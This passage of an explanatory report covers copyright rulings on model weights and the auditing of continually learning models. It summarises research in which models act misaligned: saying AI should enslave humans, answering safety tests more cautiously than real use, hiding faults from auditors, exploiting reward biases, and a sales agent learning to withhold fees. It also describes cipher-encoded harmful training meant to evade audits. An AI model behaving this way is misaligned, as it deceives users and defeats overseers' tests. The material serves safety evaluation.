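Under the opinion, regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data concerned and, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The opinion doesn't prescribe a technical method of deletion. A company with one adapter per source would lose much less under such an order than one that had merged everything into a single set of weights. Revived knowledge is also legally relevant under the test for anonymity, because further training may count as a means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

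### Whether weights contain a copy

Copyright cases raise a similar question about protected works. In GEMA v OpenAI, the German music-rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine songs, and the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in its favour on 11 November 2025. The court held that memorising lyrics in a model is an act of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying for automated analysis, covered the preparation of the training data but not the memorisation.

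OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns rather than particular texts. The court relied on what the models could produce. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simple requests, such as for a song's chorus, returned large parts of the lyrics almost unchanged. GEMA didn't have to show which weights held the lyrics. PwC's *LG München* adds that the court compared the training lyrics with the outputs and considered the lyrics too long and complex to match by chance.

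OpenAI appealed. It believes the ruling rests on a misunderstanding of how models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026). In July 2026, the law firm Hogan Lovells' case page, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, listed the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The same Munich chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno. According to its press release, published by DATEV, six songs, including "Daddy Cool", were reproducibly contained in two versions of Suno's model. GEMA had entered each song's lyrics, title and style but nothing about the melody, and the model still produced recognisable music. The court found that storing the model on servers in Germany infringed copyright there. It also held that US fair use didn't excuse the copying during training in the United States.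 This judgment isn't final either.

The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge wrote, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and don't store one. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs before the judgment. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes this partly to the lack of evidence that any training took place in Britain.

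The two courts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In London, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes, both sides accepted that the weights stored no visual information from the training images. In Munich, the parties disputed whether the weights stored training data, and the court had lyrics produced by the model as evidence. A British court could therefore rule differently on a language model that recites its training data without contradicting the facts of the Getty case.

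The judge let Getty appeal because no court had considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, according to Mondaq. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty was taking the case to the Court of Appeal that week.

For a company that trains a memory on its own work, the Munich reasoning matters most when the model memorises someone else's wording, such as a licensed report. Copyright protects expression, not facts, so a model that learns a meeting is on Thursday has not copied anything protected. Under data protection law, however, a fact about a person is personal data no matter how the model phrases it.

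A developer can face a copyright claim even if it keeps a protected text out of a model's weights, as the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice shows. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over Gemini's use of its news articles. In an opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles and considered the questions about training hypothetical. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), Szpunar thought the text and data mining exception would in principle permit such training if the developer had lawful access and the owner hadn't reserved the rights.

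Szpunar saw more risk in retrieval. A chatbot that fetches an article and answers from it may infringe the publisher's rights if it bypasses a paywall. It may also infringe them if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. Landauro and Foo (2026) report in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that the opinion doesn't bind the court, but that the court usually follows its advisers and will rule in the coming months.

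## Auditing a model whose weights keep changing

Any change to a model's weights produces a new checkpoint, whether the developer corrects a date, deletes a document or trains on last week's conversations. Any earlier safety tests were run on the old checkpoint. A developer that releases two or three versions a year can test each one before release, but Cursor's five-hour training cycle, run without a break, would produce about 1,750 versions a year.

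### How a test result goes out of date

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to explain the problem. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. If its weights stay frozen after release, these findings hold until the next version. But if the weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, six months later people are using a model that nobody has tested.

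CodeBot could change a lot in that time without anyone attacking it. Security researchers might discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it would get better at exploiting such vulnerabilities. Users often object when it refuses a request, and many truthfully say they are testing their own systems, so training on user satisfaction would teach it to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and answer those more cautiously.

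Drift in refusals seems the most likely of these changes, because user satisfaction is a poor signal of whether a refusal was right. A criminal who asks for malware is also satisfied when he gets it, so complying raises the reward whether or not the model judged the person correctly.

Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that today's tests are too expensive to repeat continually as a model's weights change. These tests include fixed benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce a total of 720,000 new checkpoints a day. The reinforcement learning that developers use to align a model is also too expensive to repeat after every update.

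Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable. If test conversations end up in the training data, the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Keeping the conversations out helps, but a company that repeatedly picks the checkpoint with the best test scores will still favour models that happen to suit those tests.

Chan suggests two checks that take fewer resources. One is to run classifiers while people use the model, including simple ones that use its internal activations and need a fraction of the compute of a second language model. The other is metamorphic testing, which checks how answers relate to each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. If traffic laws change, a self-driving car should drive differently, but it should still obey the law equally well by day and by night. Similarly, if a meeting moves, an assistant's answer should change,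 but it should still name the same day however someone words the question. An assistant that is consistently wrong would pass this test. Chan doubts that the two checks would be enough.

### Evidence that updates change unrelated behaviour

CodeBot is imaginary, but researchers have often compared real models before and after fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers that was not meant to make models less safe. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to about 32 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to about 16 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

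Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also produce others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect almost vanished when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the misalignment seems to have come more from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions than from the code itself.

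The researchers had selected those eight questions, and the rate was lower on a wider set. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect varies considerably between questions, so a short test can easily miss it. They found some signs that a model's activations before fine-tuning predict which answers will shift, which might help auditors choose better questions.

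Reading the training data won't always reveal the risk. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in experiments on what they call subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. In another experiment, the numbers came from a misaligned model, and nearly 10 percent of the copy's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1 percent for the control models.

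The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. This offers little reassurance about weight memory, because some of the best methods for writing facts into weights train a model on text it wrote itself.

Temporary updates can also weaken safety training. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports this effect even when models trained on the user's own prompt, without any harmful data.

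A more realistic case comes from the publisher Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) further trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B, mainly for legal, tax and news work, and took care to preserve its other abilities. They also tested Snowdon, a version they had trained to hold different values.

| Safety score | Original model | Thomson | Snowdon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 85.3 |
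| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 42.2 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| Average | 71.4 | 83.6 | 68.7 |

Thomson's average rose by 12 points although two of its three scores fell. A company that looked only at the average would approve the update without noticing the declines.

Each of these experiments measured the result of a single training programme. They do not show whether hundreds of small updates, each followed by a few tests, would add up to a large change or partly cancel out.

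### Testing where a model is heading

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that evaluators should stop treating a learning system as a fixed object and study the whole course of its behaviour. They distinguish three levels of learning after release:

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| CL1, in-context | The text in the context window | One session |
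| CL2, storage-based | An outside store of notes or documents | Across sessions |
| CL3, parameter-based | The weights or other settings of the system | Across sessions |

A system can combine these levels. The scheme leaves out new versions from the developer and fine-tuning that a user starts deliberately, because neither happens automatically in response to experience.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use z for everything that a system carries forward, including its context, notes and weights. The system gives answer y to question x with probability p(y | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, but in a learning system each exchange produces a new z, so the same question can get a different answer next month. Since z is too large to examine directly, they summarise it as a behavioural profile of what the system can do and what it tends to do.

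One proposal is to build sandboxes in which many copies of a system go through long periods of simulated use. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the answers, or let the system choose its own next step. At regular intervals they would switch off learning so that the system doesn't train on the tests, test its abilities and tendencies, and then let it continue. The results would show what kinds of behaviour ordinary use can lead to, and how much effort an attacker would need to produce something worse.

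The same records could be used to train a predictive monitor, which would forecast a system's later profile from its present state and upcoming interactions, with an estimate of the uncertainty. For CodeBot, it might predict that another month of arguments over refusals would probably push the refusal rate below an agreed limit.

Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two obstacles at length. The first is that tiny differences in a system's state or experience may grow until forecasting becomes impossible, as in weather prediction. The second is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, including a harmful one that only a rare series of inputs leads to. A single simulated history that ends in the harmful pattern would prove it exists, but a thousand histories could all end harmlessly without ruling it out.

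Developers can make forecasting easier by choosing contractive update rules, which bring similar systems closer together. The two-weight layer from earlier sections has this property. Training on the same two meetings moves its weights from (0, 0) to (4.92, 2.56), or from (0, 1) to (4.44, 2.92). The distance between the two versions shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so a small mistake about the starting weights would matter less over time. Large networks are not guaranteed to behave this way. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, and add circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when its behaviour becomes hard to predict.

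This is a research proposal, and its value depends on how closely simulated users resemble real ones. Evaluators must also think of the right things to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often, which hardly anyone would have thought to test for.

### Comparing the model before and after

An operator usually has both the old and the new checkpoint, so an auditor can look for surprises by studying the difference between them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with activations, the vectors that a model's layers produce as it reads. They ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

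δⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ (h′ₙⱼ − hₙⱼ)

Here hₙⱼ and h′ₙⱼ are the old and new models' vectors at position j of text n, and N is the number of texts. The average difference, δ, revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts had nothing to do with it. When the team translated δ into words for a model trained on false facts about cakes, the results included "culinary". When they added a multiple of δ to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model responded to a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth stocks. They gave clues like these to GPT-5 and had it investigate what each of 33 models had learned.

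In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to describe its own weight changes. They made 4,760 small adapters for the model. Each adapter made it talk about a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these adapters and tested whether the model, with this new adapter attached, could answer "What topic were you trained on?" for the remaining 100.

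In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger models and a much wider range of behaviours. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden faults, such as excessive deference to the user. These models had also been trained not to admit their faults.

In these three studies, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a company would face. The team downloaded 213 adapters that other people had made for their own purposes and measured how each one changed a model's replies to 1,523 harmful prompts. They then trained models to report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud.

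| Method | What it had to find | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | The broad aim of training | 91% of models | 39% for an investigator without the clues |
| Goel and colleagues' adapter | A hidden topic | 4.76 out of 5 | 1.21 when asking the model directly |
| Shenoy and colleagues' adapter | A hidden fault, with ten guesses | 59% | 53% for the next-best tool |
| Yoshida and colleagues' adapter | Unplanned safety changes, in new models and new categories | 56.3% (Qwen), 51.9% (Gemma) | 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the commonest answer |

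The methods did best on the most artificial tests. On unplanned changes, the Gemma result was barely better than always giving the same answer. Yoshida and colleagues' method did better in categories it had seen before, scoring 72.6 percent for Qwen and 60.6 percent for Gemma.

Activation differences are especially weak for auditing continual learning. Minder and colleagues found that mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text kept their investigator from identifying the aim of the fine-tuning, and that training for general chat left little or no trace. A weekly update based on many people's work would be a similar mixture. Replay would add more unrelated data, so a company that uses it to prevent forgetting may make its updates harder to interpret.

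The models' descriptions of themselves also had large gaps. Goel and colleagues' adapter could name a hidden topic but identified none of the 100 secret codes, perhaps because the model would have needed to work backwards from a check that it normally only runs forwards. An adapter trained to report topics was nearly useless at summarising news stories that a model had learned. Shenoy and colleagues examined a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in a reward system. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without, but never reported that it was trying to get high reward scores. Their adapter also often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have.

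*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) needs only the weights. It compares an update with a collection of known harmful and harmless ones, and in one test it ranked a harmful update above a harmless one 99.1 percent of the time. However, it requires a trusted starting checkpoint and detects only training that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

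Comparing the two models' answers is sometimes enough to show what changed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), both methods tested detected that a model with emergent misalignment gave harmful advice, but neither detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. They showed only that the second model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but wasn't what the researchers had trained it to do.

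Oxford AIGI hopes that auditors will eventually be able to monitor the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. If auditors knew, for example, which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update and might notice damage before the behaviour changed. The tools for this are not ready, and most interpretability methods assume that the model stays the same.

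### An audit in six steps

An auditor first has to establish which model people are actually using. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, identifies a checkpoint because changing even one weight gives a different code. The auditor should also record the adapters, standing instructions, memory files and software settings, since each can affect answers. These records can't establish what every user is getting if the server sends some users to a different version, as in an A/B test, or if the company supplies one file and runs another. Outside auditors therefore need continuing access to the running system.

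The auditor then reads the log of every update since the last approved checkpoint, looking for unfamiliar sources, changed rewards and text written by models. Even a complete log can look harmless, as a list of numbers from an owl-loving model would. An attacker can also teach a model a cipher and then train it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher. Shenoy and colleagues built nine such models. Their adapter, combined with a program that summarised its reports, detected the problem 57.8 percent of the time.

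The third step is to measure drift, meaning how far the model has moved from the version that passed full testing. One measure is

D = average over x of KL( p₀(y | x) ‖ pₜ(y | x) )

where the prompts x stay the same at every audit, and p₀ and pₜ are the answer probabilities of the tested and current models. If D passes a limit, the company has to repeat the full evaluation, which is one form of the "drift bounds" that Oxford AIGI suggests. The comparison has to be with the tested version. If each update lowered the refusal rate by 0.1 points, nobody comparing neighbouring versions would notice, but at five updates a day the rate would fall by 15 points in a month.

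An average can miss a rare but serious change. If an update greatly alters the answer to one prompt in 10,000, with a divergence of 5 on that prompt, D rises by only 0.0005. A test can also miss a change altogether if it leaves out the affected prompts. In the two-weight layer, moving the weights from (3, 4) to (7, 1) changes the answer for the budget meeting from the 3rd to the 7th but leaves the answer for the staff meeting at the 5th, so an auditor who asked only about the staff meeting would see no drift.

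Next, the auditor repeats the most important tests, giving both versions the same prompts. The tests should cover refusals, dangerous abilities and the everyday tasks that users depend on, and some should be kept secret from the people who train the model. If none of 300 randomly chosen prompts produces a harmful answer, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such prompts would. A test of this size would probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 prompts.

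Repeated tests also produce false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per version, testing 1,750 versions a year would produce 17 or 18 false alarms, and staff might start to ignore alarms. Fixed tests miss changes that nobody expected, so *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for differences automatically and then checks them statistically.

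In the fifth step, the auditor inspects the difference between the two versions using the methods described above. The baseline matters here too. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reported two planted behaviours in 22 to 26 percent of answers when a model had acquired them after the adapter's training, but in only 8 to 10 percent when the behaviour was already in the starting model. If each audit treats the last approved version as normal, a fault that one audit misses becomes harder to find later. Keeping the original release as a second baseline would help.

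Finally, someone approves the update or rolls it back. The company should set a separate limit for each score in advance, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. Rolling back doesn't recall emails an agent has already sent. It also leaves behind any notes and training examples the faulty version wrote, and these could bring the fault back.

This last step works only if there is a gap between learning and release. Cursor tests each new checkpoint before users get it, but when a model updates its weights during a conversation, nobody has time to approve the changes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls it plausible that companies will keep freely learning agents mostly in-house and release tested snapshots of them. For frequent updates, a company could automate the first four steps and inspect the model closely only at regular intervals and when an update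 exceeds a limit. Small faults could then persist until the next inspection.

### Text memory needs testing too

Defenders of weight memory can reply that an assistant with frozen weights also changes as its notes accumulate. Oxford AIGI treats retrieval and saved memories as a separate matter because they don't change the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues count them as continual learning and note that models can already lose some of their safety behaviour within a long conversation. Their argument is better, because the behaviour of the whole system is what matters to users. If someone filled an assistant's memory with bad advice, a hash of the weights would show no change.

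*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains why systems that keep learning are hard to test before release. Automated tools can put a new model through thousands of scenarios, but after release an agent may gather months of memories in which one event led to another. Evaluators could write an artificial memory of the same length, at some expense, but it might lack those causal connections. The post still expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be enough when memory is text and its effects are limited.

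An agent can also learn bad habits from its job. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour. A sales agent could store a similar lesson in its weights or in a note such as "Customers agree faster if I mention the fee last".

An auditor of text memory should follow the same six steps, but several are easier because people can read and delete individual notes. Removing all the notes restores the system that passed the original tests, provided the instructions and software are the same.

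### Rules for systems that learn after release

Most rules for AI models rely heavily on testing before release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, warn that continual learning could weaken this approach. They suggest monitoring models after release, but think much will depend on how companies build continual learning.

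The EU's AI Act has two provisions for high-risk systems that keep learning, such as software that screens job applicants. One of them, Article 15(4), covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of its later input. If such software learns from hiring decisions it influenced, an early bias could reinforce itself. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

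A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of its rules for high-risk AI. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves this to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

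The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might allow a program that reads X-rays to train on images from new scanners, as long as its accuracy stays above a stated level. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI software two years later.

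Both systems suit products whose makers can describe future changes in advance. The maker of a workplace assistant can't list what it will learn from employees, but could specify which data it may learn from, how far it may drift and which tests each update must pass. Neither set of rules requires the maker to specify these things unless the assistant has a high-risk use, such as evaluating staff, or serves as a medical device.
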